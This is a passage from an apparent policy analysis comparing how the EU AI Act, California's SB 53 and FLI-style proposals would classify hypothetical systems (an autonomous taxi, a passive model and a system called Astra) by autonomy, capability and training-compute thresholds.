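The taxi is in RT-2 because it is autonomous and expert. The EU AI Act classifies high-risk systems by their intended use and systemic-risk models by their capabilities and potential impact, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. The European Commission gives autonomous vehicles as a possible example of a high-risk system, though their detailed safety requirements come mainly from vehicle law. SB 53 leaves taxis to other California rules. Neither Europe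 nor California treats a taxi that drives badly more lightly than one that drives well, which makes more sense than adding a point for competence.

The passive model causes the widest disagreement, and FLI's and Aguirre's wordings already differ on it. The EU's presumption applies whether or not the model is passive, because its training used five times the computation that triggers it. The developer could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is well behind the leading ones, but could not rely on its passivity as a safeguard. California's law doesn't cover the model because its training used only half the required computation, even though the developer is large and somebody might turn the model into an agent in an afternoon.

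All three rules cover Astra. FLI's would prohibit its deployment until OpenAI proved that Astra was controllable. The EU's requires OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks, and California's mainly requires it to publish its safety practices and report serious incidents.

The agreement about Astra also depends on how much computation it took. At the rates of algorithmic progress given earlier, in about one to two years another developer could match Astra with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and SB 53 would not apply to the new model. In roughly two and a half to four years, a developer could do it with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's presumption would not apply then either, and the Commission would have to designate the model individually. The system would still belong in RT-3 if regulators could show it had all three properties.
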